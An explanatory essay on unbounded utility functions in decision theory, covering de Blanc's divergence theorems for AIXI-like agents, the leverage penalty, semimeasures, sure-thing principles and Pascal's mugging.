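The first of these ideas is familiar from ordinary notation. A program that prints ten to the power of ten needs only a few more characters to print ten to the power of that number. If each extra character adds eight bits and each bit halves the prior probability, three more characters make the hypothesis about 17 million times less probable, while the number grows from 11 digits to more than ten billion.

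A slowly rising utility function doesn't help either. In the toy model of future population, changing utility from the number of people to its square root made the expectation finite. Here the sum doesn't converge even if utility is the logarithm of the logarithm of the output, because that function is still computable and unbounded. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

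The result depends heavily on the assumption about lower bounds. An agent could in principle give every computable function a positive probability and still keep its expectations finite, by dividing the probability of each hypothesis by the size of the utility it yields. But no computable rule could then supply the lower bounds, because it would have to give an answer for every program, and calculating the bounds would mean running programs that might never halt.

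Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and whose utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of observations. De Blanc replaces the assumption that utility is computable with the assumption that a program can read the beginning of some sequences and calculate a minimum utility that holds for every continuation, with no limit on how high these minimums go. The expected utility of every policy is then either plus infinity or undefined. If a program can also calculate maximums that go arbitrarily low, expected utility is undefined for every policy.

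The difference in expected utility between two actions doesn't converge either. In both proofs, the hypotheses that cause the divergence give the same result whatever the agent does next. Even if these cancel out when the agent compares actions A and B, it must also give positive probability to programs that provide an enormous utility only if it chooses A, and to others that do so only if it chooses B. The same argument then gives infinitely many terms of at least 1 in favour of each action.

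De Blanc mentions several ways to avoid this result and thinks bounding utility is perhaps the simplest. He also questions the assumption that utility depends only on observations, which is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their friends and not about the friends themselves. Without this assumption, the theorem no longer applies, though he thinks the argument might extend to some other utility functions.

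An uncomputable utility function can also keep expected utility finite. De Blanc's example sets the utility of a sequence equal to the length of the shortest program that generates it. His sample prior gives the i-th program a weight of 1/2ⁱ, while program length grows only about as fast as the logarithm of i, so expected utility is finite. Unbounded utility can therefore be compatible with such a prior, but an agent with these preferences would want to observe noise and could not calculate how much it valued anything.

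### Ruling some hypotheses out

De Blanc's remaining suggestion is to consider fewer hypotheses. Phil Goetz unintentionally illustrated this when he proposed a counterexample to the 2007 theorem in an online discussion. The i-th hypothesis on his list has probability 3/4ⁱ and yields slightly less than 2ⁱ units of utility. Utility has no upper limit, but the expected utility can't exceed 3, for the same reason as in the integrable gamble with probabilities 3/4ⁿ.

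Other participants replied that Goetz could not choose the list himself, because de Blanc requires the agent to consider every computable function that fits its observations. One participant described a function that agrees with Goetz's fourth hypothesis on every input tried so far and outputs −k for any other input k. The agent's observations fit both functions, so it must give both a positive probability. Goetz accepted the correction.

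His example still shows that an agent with fewer hypotheses can have unbounded utility and finite expectations. Suppose the agent considers only a fixed list of programs, all known to halt. It can run each program on as many inputs as it likes, check how large the resulting utilities are, and reduce the program's prior probability accordingly. If the probability of the n-th program is proportional to 1/2ⁿ divided by 1 plus the largest absolute value of the utility it yields on the first n inputs, every input has a finite expected utility.

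The drawback is that the agent can never learn some hypotheses. We can construct a new function from any computable list of such programs by repeating the known outputs and, for the n-th untried input, adding 1 to the n-th program's output. This function is computable, but no program on the list computes it. The agent gives it probability 0, so no evidence would persuade the agent that it is the true function.

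Some exclusions sound harmless. One participant in the discussion gave the example of ruling out the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold except on one particular day. Excluding such possibilities is probably a reasonable tradeoff for an agent that works in a familiar setting. It is less attractive for an agent whose designers chose a very general prior so that it could learn any pattern a program can produce.

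### The leverage penalty

The agent would be better off with an independent reason to consider high stakes improbable. *Pascal's Muggle* takes one from the economist Robin Hanson. If one person decides the fate of N others, very few people in that world can have that role, so an agent should think it correspondingly unlikely that it is that person. The resulting *leverage penalty* multiplies the probability of being able to affect N people by roughly 1/N. Yudkowsky combines it with a complexity penalty and writes that he cannot see a better candidate for a prior.

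The combination keeps the expected number of people affected finite, because the N in the stakes cancels the 1/N in the probability and leaves only the complexity weights, which have a finite sum. The importance of the stranger's offer then depends on the evidence for it rather than on how many lives he mentions. Yudkowsky admits that the resulting state of mind is odd. Evidence that makes the stranger's claim a trillion times more probable also makes the offer a trillion times more important, but if N is large enough, the agent is still practically certain that he is lying.

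Hanson's reasoning depends on the number of people affected, so it doesn't cover every large stake. The stranger might instead offer one person a moment of pleasure N times as intense as any ordinary one. The agent could extend the penalty by dividing the probability by the utility at stake, but then its beliefs would depend on what it values. Two agents with the same evidence and different tastes would disagree about whether the stranger was telling the truth.

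Alex Mennen makes a more fundamental objection in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*. He considers an agent whose utility is proportional to the number of people and which chooses one policy for all its copies. If the stranger claims to control N lives, a defender of the penalty can point to a much more likely hypothesis, that there are N copies of the agent and a small fraction of them meet impostors. If the policy is to pay, a vast number of copies lose five dollars for nothing, so the agent should refuse.

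But there might also be N² copies, N of whom meet honest strangers who each control N lives. Once the agent considers this possibility, it should pay. It should refuse again after considering N² copies who all meet impostors, and pay again after considering N³ copies, N² of whom meet honest strangers. Mennen compares this to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which doesn't converge, though we can group its terms so that it appears to equal 0 or 1. If the agent considers only a few salient hypotheses, it gets an answer, but the answer depends on which hypothesis it considers last.

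The difficulty arises because the argument for the penalty doesn't make the expected *population* finite. The penalty can still help an agent that counts only the effects of its own individual choice, since those effects can be finite in expectation, but the agent then needs a rule for comparing options whose total expected utilities are infinite. Mennen's objection is decisive if the agent's copies all choose as it does, because a larger population then gives its policy more influence.

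In that case the probabilities can be undefined too. Suppose there is either one person or two, with equal probability, and everyone can bet on which. An agent that adds up everyone's winnings should accept odds of up to 2:1 on there being two people, because if there are two, both win the bet. The agent in effect weights each possibility by its population. By the same method, the probability that the stranger is honest is the expected number of people who meet honest strangers divided by the expected number who meet any such stranger. If both numbers are infinite, the ratio is undefined, and so is the probability.

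Mennen concludes that utility should either be bounded or rise slowly enough for expected utility to converge under any beliefs the agent could have in practice. Whether an unbounded utility function can rise slowly enough depends on which beliefs those are. De Blanc's theorem shows that no computable one can for an agent with a prior of the kind he describes.

### When some of the probability is missing

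The priors of agents like AIXI also break the assumption that probabilities add up to 1. Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses eventually stop producing observations, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1 (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*). A *semimeasure* is an assignment of probabilities that allows this shortfall.

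In a simple example from Wyeth and Hutter, half of the probability disappears before the first symbol. Sequences that start with 0 have a total probability of 1/4, and so do sequences that start with 1. Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 4 to the first group and 10 to the second. These contribute 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 to its expected utility, and the question is what to do about the missing half:

- It could rescale the remaining probabilities to 1/2 each, which gives an expected utility of 7.
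- It could interpret the missing half as the chance that the sequence ends there, often described as the agent's death. It must then assign a utility to the empty history. If that utility is 0, the total is 3.5, and if it is 6, the total is 6.5.
- It could interpret the missing half as ignorance about how the sequence continues. If it assumes the worst, it gives the missing half a utility of 4, and the total is 5.5.

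Wyeth and Hutter prove that, under the death interpretation, each semimeasure matches exactly one countably additive probability over finite and infinite histories. As in Stinchcombe's repair for de Finetti's lottery, the missing probability belongs to states that the original set left out.

Under the ignorance interpretation, the semimeasure represents a set of probability functions, each of which distributes the missing probability differently among the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter calculate expected utility with the *Choquet integral*, which generalises the ordinary integral to probabilities that aren't additive. When utility is bounded, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility under any probability function in the set.

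The interpretation can change what the agent does. In another of their examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky one with a reward of 2. Each time it takes the risk, there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before it receives the reward. A reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Always playing safe is worth 1. If nothing follows the end of the interaction, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent should play safe. Under the ignorance interpretation, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, because the example has no smaller reward. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take it.

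If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the two interpretations agree, since the worst that can happen is to receive nothing from then on. AIXI's usual formula for expected reward is then a special case of the Choquet integral. But Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter observed in 2016 that when all rewards are negative, an agent that counts death as 0 will seek it out. The zero point of a utility scale is normally arbitrary, but not when the agent automatically gives some of the probability a utility of 0.

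Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a chance of death, and they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Their approach has the computational advantage that if a program can approximate a non-negative, continuous utility function from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value, it can approximate the Choquet integral in the same way. This guarantee does not hold in general under the death interpretation when rewards can be negative.

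Their approach covers many goals besides reward, but it doesn't solve the problems of unbounded utility. To guarantee that a best policy exists, they require utility to be *continuous*, meaning that a long enough initial part of any infinite history determines its utility as precisely as one likes. Without this condition, even a bounded utility function can leave the agent with no best option. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t brings a reward of 1 − 1/t, with no discount for delay. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that never presses the button gets nothing.

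Wyeth and Hutter also assume finitely many actions and observations at each step, so a continuous utility function on histories must be bounded. The missing probability wouldn't help an agent with unbounded utility either, because de Blanc's 2007 proof doesn't depend on probabilities adding up to 1.

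## Which principles conflict once utility is unbounded?

The worst conflicts that unbounded utility causes are between a few plausible principles about preferences. The proofs that these principles contradict each other start from the agent's preferences between gambles and don't involve infinite sums. A better way to add up gains and losses therefore wouldn't resolve the conflicts, though one of the many methods mathematicians have for giving a value to a divergent series might suit the Pasadena game.

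Giving the St Petersburg gamble a hyperreal or surreal utility doesn't help either. These number systems include infinite numbers of many different sizes, but Russell and Isaacs's argument that no outcome is exactly as good as the gamble applies to outcomes with these utilities too. An ordinary gap among outcomes, by contrast, could be filled. For example, a one-in-six chance of a dollar may be worth a sixth of a dollar to someone, and although no coin has that value, a mint could make one.

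### Lin's two tickets

Russell and Isaacs' main example is Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount, however large. She ranks finite gambles by their expected value, and she prefers any option that is sure to be at least as good as another and might be better.

Lin owns ticket A, which pays the winnings from a St Petersburg gamble in dollars. Someone in Long Beach offers her $100 plus ticket B, a St Petersburg gamble on a different coin, in exchange for A. The trip costs $50, so trading would leave her with B plus $50. She prefers that to A, so she goes. Before trading, she learns that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, which makes B worth $16. The trade would now bring her $116, but A is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home. She has lost $50, so she is worse off in every state than if she had never left.

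She would have done the same whatever B had paid. Before leaving home, Lin could therefore have known that she would prefer to keep A once she learned the result. (If she doesn't consider B plus $50 better than A, then she must consider A plus $50 better than B, and the same story works with the tickets exchanged.)

A more careful Lin would foresee this and stay at home, but in a variant of the story foresight costs her money. The owner of B is on his way to her, and she can pay $50 to avoid him. If they meet, he will tell her what A pays and then offer her B in exchange for A plus $100. Lin knows that she would accept, because any result for A is finite. She would then have B minus $100, which she now considers worse than A minus $50, so she pays the $50. She would have been better off in every state if she had met him and refused to trade.

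The agent with the mixed lottery also paid to avoid information, but its probabilities violated countable additivity, and Lin's do not.

### From finitely many answers to infinitely many

Lin's preferences about the tickets change in a predictable direction when she learns a result. Russell and Isaacs rule this out with the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. It applies to any partition of the states into countably many non-null events. If B is at least as good as A given each of these events, then B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also strictly better given one of them, it is strictly better overall. Given some standard background assumptions, the principle restricted to finite partitions is equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle.

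Lin violates it as follows:

1. Divide the states according to the toss on which A's coin first lands heads. (The coin never lands heads with probability zero, so we can put that possibility in any cell.)
2. Given any cell, A pays a known finite sum, while B is still a full St Petersburg gamble. Lin prefers B in every cell, so by the principle she must prefer B overall.
3. Now divide the states according to the toss on which B's coin first lands heads. Lin prefers A in every cell, so she must prefer A overall.

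She can't do both. Goodsell uses a partition that leads to yet another answer. Its kth cell contains the states in which the later of the two first heads comes on toss k. Given any such cell, each ticket has only finitely many possible prizes, and the two tickets have the same chance of each prize. So Lin is indifferent in every cell, and the principle requires her to be indifferent overall.

We can also state the principle for gambles with known probabilities, as *Countable Independence*. If each gamble in an infinite list X₁, X₂, … is at most as good as the corresponding gamble in a second list Y₁, Y₂, …, then a mixture of the Xs is at most as good as a mixture of the Ys with the same probabilities. It is strictly worse if some Xₙ with positive probability is also strictly worse than Yₙ. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom implies this only for finite mixtures.

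Countable Independence rules out any gamble that is better than all its possible outcomes. Suppose X is such a gamble, a mixture of outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. X is also a mixture, with the same probabilities, of infinitely many copies of itself, since a lottery in which every prize is a ticket for X is no different from X. Each copy of X is better than the corresponding outcome. By Countable Independence, the mixture of copies is better than the mixture of outcomes, so X is better than itself. The same argument rules out a gamble that is worse than all its outcomes.

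The proof that P7 forces utility to be bounded also relied on a gamble better than all its prizes. But Russell and Isaacs don't need P7 as an axiom to support Countable Independence. They use arguments that decision theorists already use for the finite principle. One is that an agent should not choose a dominated plan just because it is going to learn something. Another uses I. J. Good's proof that, under suitable idealisations, an orthodox expected utility maximiser never prefers to decide with less information.

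The philosopher Frank Arntzenius gives a further argument, about advice. If a friend shares your beliefs and utilities and has learned something he isn't allowed to tell you, surely you should follow his advice on how to act. A friend who has seen B's result will advise Lin to keep A, whatever the result was, but a friend who has seen A's result will advise her to take B. Lin can predict today what each would advise, and she can't follow both.

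### Infinite choices and binding

Lin could avoid her loss by *resolute choice*, settling on a plan at the start and sticking to it. She would then go to Long Beach and trade, even after learning that B was worth $16. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, because her preferences would guide only one decision, the choice of a plan. Resolute choice would also require her to sell A for $116, even though she values it above any finite sum.

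Defenders of *time-slice rationality* deny that rationality constrains how choices at different times fit together. On this view, Lin at home and Lin on the doorstep are like two players in a game, who can each choose rationally and still produce a result that is bad for both. Russell and Isaacs reply that this would equally excuse an agent who violated the finite sure-thing principle. They also think the argument doesn't need requirements across time, because it can rest on the plan Lin endorses now rather than on what she will do later.

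Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne claimed in 2004 that "In infinite cases, rationality does not require one to choose one's dominant options". Russell and Isaacs separate two arguments for this, one of which is about choices between infinitely many options. If an agent can name any whole number and receive that many units of utility, every option is worse than some other, so we can hardly criticise the agent for choosing a dominated one.

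This helps with the kind of Dutch book against agents with unbounded utility that Vann McGee described in 1999. (McGee himself thought it unreasonable to insist that utility be bounded.) We can build such a Dutch book from a fair coin that someone tosses until it lands heads:

| | Loses | Wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 1 unit if the first heads is on toss 1 | 3 units if it is on toss 2 | 1/4 |
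| Bet 2 | 4 units if it is on toss 2 | 9 units if it is on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| Bet 3 | 10 units if it is on toss 3 | 21 units if it is on toss 4 | 1/16 |

The bets continue in this way: each bet's possible win is 1 unit more than twice its possible loss, and the next bet's possible loss is 1 unit more than that win. Every bet is favourable, but an agent that accepts them all loses exactly 1 unit whichever toss gives the first heads. For example, if the first heads is on toss 3, the agent wins 9 units on bet 2 and loses 10 on bet 3. Unlike the bets against de Finetti's lottery, these lead to a loss even for an agent whose probabilities are countably additive.

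An agent that accepts only the first million bets faces no problem, since its expected utility is almost half a unit. Accepting one more would be slightly better. There is no best place to stop, so the agent can reasonably pick a large number of bets and stop there, as it can when naming a number.

Lin doesn't have this excuse, because staying at home would have been better in every state than what she did, and no other available plan was better in every state than staying at home.

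Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's other argument does apply to her. They argue that in some two-round games, the agent reasons faultlessly in each round and loses only because it can't bind its future self. But this is the time-slice reply again, and it applies to finite cases too. Russell and Isaacs conclude that neither argument justifies accepting the finite sure-thing principle while rejecting the countable one.

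### Three gambles with the same chances

Unbounded utility also causes trouble for an agent that never learns anything between its choices. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009), in *Preference for equivalent random variables*, showed that two principles about comparing and combining gambles then become incompatible. Goodsell presents the proof with two coins. Someone tosses a nickel until it lands heads for the first time, on toss n, and then tosses a dime once. Three gambles pay as follows:

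| | Dime lands heads | Dime lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| X₂ | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 |
| X₃ | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ |

All three are St Petersburg gambles. X₂, for instance, pays 2 units with probability 1/2 (if the dime lands tails), 4 units with probability 1/4 (if the dime lands heads and n is 1), and so on. But X₂ and X₃ together pay 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 units, while two claims on X₁ pay 2ⁿ⁺¹, so X₂ + X₃ − 2X₁ is 2 in every state.

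*Stochastic Equivalence* is the principle that two gambles are equally good if they give each outcome the same probability. *Coherent Indifference* is the principle that if two gambles are equally good, then gaining one and losing the other is as good as nothing. Stochastic Equivalence implies that X₁, X₂ and X₃ are equally good. Coherent Indifference then implies that X₂ − X₁ and X₁ − X₃ are each as good as nothing. These two differences are therefore equally good, so gaining the first and losing the second is also as good as nothing. But that combination is X₂ + X₃ − 2X₁, a sure gain of 2 units.

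Suppose an agent owns X₂ and X₃. It is willing to swap X₂ for a claim on X₁, and then X₃ for another claim on X₁, because it considers each swap even. After both swaps, it is 2 units poorer in every state.

This couldn't happen if the three gambles had the same finite expected utility, because their differences would then have an expected utility of 0. Here, X₂ − X₁ is 2ⁿ if the dime lands heads and 2 − 2ⁿ if it lands tails. The expected gains and losses are both infinite, so the difference has no expected utility. Yet for any given n, X₂ is better by 1 unit on average.

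Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane respond by giving up Stochastic Equivalence. Their *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, an earlier version of the paper, extends de Finetti's theory of coherence to unbounded gambles and shows that the difference between two gambles with the same distribution must sometimes have a positive value. On this view, preferences don't depend only on utilities and probabilities, and an agent may have to prefer one gamble to another even though both offer the same chance of every prize.

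Giving up Stochastic Equivalence is a serious loss, because the agent can no longer describe each option as a list of outcomes and probabilities, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern framework does.

Goodsell considers what an agent would gain by giving up Stochastic Equivalence. *Addition Invariance*, a stronger relative of Coherent Indifference, makes X at least as good as Y exactly when X − Y is at least as good as nothing. Together with a few weak assumptions, it implies Savage's sure-thing principle and several other useful rules. But it assumes that the agent can add and subtract options. Goodsell points out that someone may be able to go swimming or to go shopping but have no option whose utility is sure to equal the sum of the two. He concludes that the benefits probably don't justify giving up Stochastic Equivalence.

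Christopher Meacham has suggested weakening one of the two principles as a compromise. For example, the weaker principle might require only that neither of two gambles with the same distribution is better than the other, not that they are equally good. This is consistent, but it leaves a great many gambles incomparable.

The three gambles also show that Stochastic Equivalence conflicts with the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Given any n, X₁ pays 2ⁿ for certain, while X₂ offers an even chance of 2ⁿ⁺¹ or 2, which is worth 2ⁿ + 1. X₂ is better by one unit in every cell, so by the countable principle it is better overall. An agent could accept this and give up Stochastic Equivalence, but it would still face Lin's problem, because the proof that Lin violates the countable principle doesn't rely on tickets A and B being equally good.

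### Contradictions without a utility function

In 2022 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, published proofs that require even less of the agent. His first result assumes neither a utility function nor complete or transitive preferences. It shows that no agent can have all three of the following properties:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there are outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on such that, for every n, the agent prefers an even chance of xₙ₊₁ or x₀ to getting xₙ for certain.
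- Dominance: if the agent prefers B₁ to A₁, B₂ to A₂, and so on, it prefers a mixture of the Bs to a mixture of the As with the same probabilities.

To prove this, let X be the gamble that yields x₀ with probability 1/2, x₁ with probability 1/4, x₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. Replace each outcome xₙ with an even chance of xₙ₊₁ or x₀. The agent prefers every replacement to the outcome it replaces, so by Dominance it prefers the new gamble to X. But the new gamble yields x₀ with probability 1/2, because every replacement has a 1/2 chance of yielding x₀. It yields x₁ with probability 1/4 (half of 1/2), x₂ with probability 1/8 (half of 1/4), and so on. The new gamble is therefore the same as X, so the agent prefers X to itself, which violates Antisymmetry.

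The proof doesn't require the outcomes to double in value. If, for every n, the agent prefers a 99.9% chance of xₙ₊₁ and a 0.1% chance of x₀ to a sure xₙ, the same proof works with a gamble that yields xₙ with probability 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ.

An agent could avoid the conflict by treating all infinitely good gambles as incomparable. It would then violate Dominance, because it would not always prefer a gamble whose every part was better. Christiano's stronger result makes this option less attractive for agents whose utility is unbounded in both directions. It replaces Dominance with *Weak Dominance*, which only compares a mixture with a sure outcome. The mixture is better than the outcome if every part of it is better, and worse if every part is worse.

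Consider a gamble that yields utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. We can divide it into parts in two ways:

- Combine 1 with −3, 9 with −27, and so on. In each pair, the gain is twice as probable as the loss but only a third as large. The pairs have expected utilities of −1/3, −3, −27 and so on, all below 0, so the gamble is worse than 0.
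- Set the 1 aside, and combine −3 with 9, −27 with 81, and so on. The pairs now have expected utilities of 1, 9, 81 and so on, which are all above 0, as is the 1. So the gamble is better than 0.

In the second set of pairs, −3 is twice as likely as 9, so the first pair is worth 2/3 × (−3) + 1/3 × 9 = 1. Each later pair is worth nine times as much as the one before.

Indifference leads to a similar contradiction. Suppose a gamble is exactly as good as 0 whenever every part of it is. Let the utilities be 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with the same probabilities as before. If we pair the outcomes starting with the first, every pair is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 0. But if we set the 1 aside and pair the rest, those pairs are also worth 0. The gamble is then an even chance of 1 unit or something worth 0, which is better than 0. This is Goodsell's alternating St Petersburg gamble on a different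 scale. Its running total never settled, and the contradiction shows that no summation method could have satisfied both principles.

Christiano's follow-up weakens the assumptions again. His earlier dominance principles required strict preferences, so an agent could violate them merely by being indifferent between all infinitely good gambles. The new version requires only that if each A is at least as good as the corresponding B, then a mixture of the As is at least as good as a mixture of the Bs. In return, it assumes transitivity and *intermediate mixtures*: if B is better than A, any mixture of the two is better than A and worse than B. The proof has four steps:

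1. Let X yield x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on with probabilities 1/3, 2/9, 4/27, 8/81 and so on, each two thirds of the one before.
2. Replace x₁ with x₀, which is worse. Then combine each later outcome xₙ₊₁ with an equal probability of x₀. Each combination is at least as good as xₙ, so replace it with xₙ.
3. The result, Y, yields x₀ with probability 1/9, x₁ with probability 8/27, x₂ with probability 16/81, and so on. No replacement made the gamble better, so X is at least as good as Y.
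4. But X is also a mixture of x₀ and Y, with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. Some further arithmetic shows that Y is better than x₀. By intermediate mixtures, Y is then better than X, which contradicts step 3.

If utility is unbounded in both directions, the follow-up can also avoid intermediate mixtures. Suppose a gamble yields utilities of 1, −2, 7, −14, 31, −62, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. If we pair the outcomes from the start, each pair is worth 0, so the gamble is at most as good as 0. If we instead set the 1 aside and pair the rest, every part is worth 1, so the gamble is at least as good as 1. By transitivity, 0 is at least as good as 1.

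Readers objected that these proofs assume an agent with preferences over every probability distribution. The proofs don't apply to an agent that ranks only integrable gambles, which also avoids the St Petersburg problem. Christiano replied that his own uncertainty about quantities such as the number of happy people seemed to diverge in the same way, so he couldn't dismiss such gambles as curiosities.

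The agent could also stop applying dominance principles to gambles that are better than all their outcomes. This would block the first proof and excuse Lin. But it doesn't help with the gamble that yields 1, −2, 7, −14 and so on, because some of its outcomes are above both 0 and 1 and others are below both. The agent would have to exempt gambles without a finite expected utility more generally.

### Giving up the countable principle

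Christiano thought that someone committed to unbounded utility should perhaps stop representing uncertainty with probabilities, although he later became more open to giving up dominance. Goodsell shows that an agent with unbounded utility can keep its probabilities if it gives up the Countable Sure Thing Principle. He proves that unbounded utility is consistent with the remaining principles, including completeness, transitivity, Savage's sure-thing principle and Stochastic Equivalence.

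Goodsell's theory also includes statewise dominance. If Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne meant that an agent may choose an option that is worse in every state than another available one, he considers that an overreaction. The agent only has to reject dominance reasoning that divides a gamble into infinitely many uncertain parts.

Even so, the agent must accept some strange preferences. If it ranks every gamble, it must rank the one that yields 1, −2, 7, −14 and so on either above 0, although we can divide it into parts that are each worth 0, or below 1, although we can also divide it into parts that are each worth 1.

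Goodsell also argues that rejecting the countable sure-thing principle weakens the case for expected utility even where the expectation is finite. An agent can evaluate a gamble with finitely many outcomes by applying the ordinary sure-thing principle to one outcome at a time. With infinitely many outcomes, it never finishes, and the most natural way to evaluate them all at once would be to use the countable principle. For example, a gamble that pays n units with probability 1/2ⁿ has an expected utility of 2, but nothing else in Goodsell's theory requires the agent to value it at exactly 2.

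Russell and Isaacs would object that Goodsell has also undermined the finite sure-thing principle, which he wants to keep. They are right that the usual excuses for Lin apply equally to finite cases. She makes only two choices, and only the number of results she might see is infinite. Someone who defends her on the grounds that each choice was rational when she made it can't then object to violating the finite principle on the grounds that doing so leads to a dominated plan.

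But one can accept the finite principle without accepting the countable one. Russell and Isaacs acknowledge that some arguments for the finite principle, such as those about long-run results and simultaneous bets, don't straightforwardly extend to the countable one. Goodsell's consistency proof points to another difference. An agent can obey the finite principle however steeply its utilities rise, but Lin can obey the countable principle only if she stops valuing money without limit or refuses to rank some gambles. A sure loss is harder to call irrational when the agent can't rule it out without changing what it values. This isn't decisive, because someone who dislikes risk in ways the finite principle forbids could make the same complaint about it.

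An agent like Lin can therefore keep the finite principle, but it needs a reason other than avoiding dominated plans. Goodsell relies on the idea that each possible outcome contributes independently to a gamble's value. Russell and Isaacs find the case for the countable principle about as strong as the case for the finite one. But they also find some unbounded preferences perfectly reasonable, and say they are "not sure what to think".

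## Should utility be bounded?

The conflicts in the previous section all require outcomes that get better or worse without limit. An agent with bounded utility has no such outcomes, so all its gambles have finite expected utilities. It can also satisfy all of Savage's postulates and avoid de Blanc's result about very general priors.

Lin wouldn't have wasted her trip either if her utility were bounded. Suppose her utility for a prize of x dollars were x/(x + 1,000), which rises with x but never reaches 1. A St Petersburg ticket would then have an expected utility of about 0.0095, the same as $9.56 for certain. She would exchange it for a ticket that she knew had won $16, but not for one that had won $8. The news about ticket B could favour either exchanging or keeping her own ticket, so it might help her choose, and she would have no reason to pay to avoid it.

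### Pascal's mugging

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger asks an agent for five dollars. He says that if the agent refuses, he will step outside the simulation we are all living in and create 3↑↑↑↑3 people who suffer. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

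The stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the agent considers suffering bad in proportion to the number of people who suffer, it should pay when the probability that he is honest, multiplied by the number of victims, outweighs the loss of five dollars. The stranger can name a number large enough to make up for the agent's initial probability, however small, unless the probability falls as fast as the number grows. Anyone who knew this could repeatedly take the agent's money.

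*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online essay in favour of bounded utility, considers the reply that an agent should refuse all threats, because an agent known to refuse will receive fewer of them. Refusing doesn't help against strangers who make threats for their own sake, but bounding utility does. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, a stranger can't threaten a loss of more than 1, however many people he mentions. An agent that gives his threat a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and values five dollars at 10⁻¹⁵ should therefore keep its money.

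Whether a bound on utility protects an agent from muggings depends on how large the bound is. Yudkowsky said it would have to be substantially less than 3↑↑↑↑3. The commenter who had questioned the whole framework objected that a bound has no size, because we can always rescale utilities to lie between 0 and 1. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky was probably using some everyday difference in utility as his unit. This reply is right, because rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the agent's whole range of utility and the value of five dollars, and that ratio determines which muggings succeed. If the range is 10³⁰ times the value of five dollars, an agent who assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to a stranger's claim can still end up paying.

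A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* posed a dilemma for bounded utility. If the bound is low enough to matter in practice, the agent seems insensitive to scale, but if it is anywhere near 3↑↑↑↑3, the agent might as well not have one.

### Describing preferences or changing them

The commenter argues that a utility function only describes preferences that satisfy certain axioms. Designers who want an AI to have human values and also obey the axioms must first turn those values into preferences that satisfy them. If the axioms are Savage's, a bounded utility function will describe those preferences. There is then no unbounded function to cut the top off, though it is natural to think of bounding that way.

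The designers could also leave out P7 and accept that an unbounded utility function may not describe the AI's preferences among infinite gambles. The commenter considers this consistent too, and objects only to assuming both that utility is unbounded and that expected utility ranks every infinite gamble.

Another participant replied that "The utility function is not up for grabs". An agent should use a bounded function if its preferences are bounded, but not just to make decisions easier. This participant cared less about the 3↑↑↑3rd new life than about the fifth, but thought that someone who cared equally about each additional life would be wrong to act as if their utility were bounded.

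The commenter answered that this argument would rule out imposing any utility function at all. Human preferences violate the axioms in many ways, so no utility function describes them exactly, and imposing one means altering them to make them coherent. Anyone who accepts that change for the sake of coherence needs to explain why the same reasons don't support a bound.

The commenter in this exchange has shown that "not up for grabs" can't defend unbounded utility functions in particular. But some changes to one's preferences are easier to accept than others. Most people who discover that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A will agree that they have made a mistake. Someone who still believes, after careful thought, that the trillionth life matters as much as the first may instead doubt P7, or doubt that every act needs a ranking.

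A third participant suggested asking how confident we are that we value lives linearly. If we aren't very confident, examining that belief may be a better use of time than inventing a decision procedure to accommodate it. The same participant warned that we might look for evidence only until we can reject the inconvenient belief.

### Total utilitarianism and risk

Total utilitarianism is the main reason people give for thinking utility is unbounded. If improving n lives is n times as good as improving one, and there is no limit to how many lives there could be, then there is no limit to how good the world could be.

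The commenter compares this to arguing that there is no maximum speed because someone travelling at any speed can throw a ball forward. Velocities don't simply add up, and the speed of light is a limit. Similarly, each new happy life can make an outcome better without adding a fixed amount to the agent's utility.

Utilitarians use "utility" to mean how well a person's life goes, which they add up across people, while decision theorists use it for numbers that describe which risks an agent will take. If N is the number of equally happy people, an agent with utility N/(N + 10¹⁰) ranks all certain outcomes as a total utilitarian does, although its utility never reaches 1. A total utilitarian therefore needs a further premise to conclude that a half chance of 2N lives is as good as N lives for certain.

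John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the usual source for that premise. Suppose that each person's preferences and our moral preferences all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that we consider one option at least as good as another whenever it is at least as good for everyone. Then our moral utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones.

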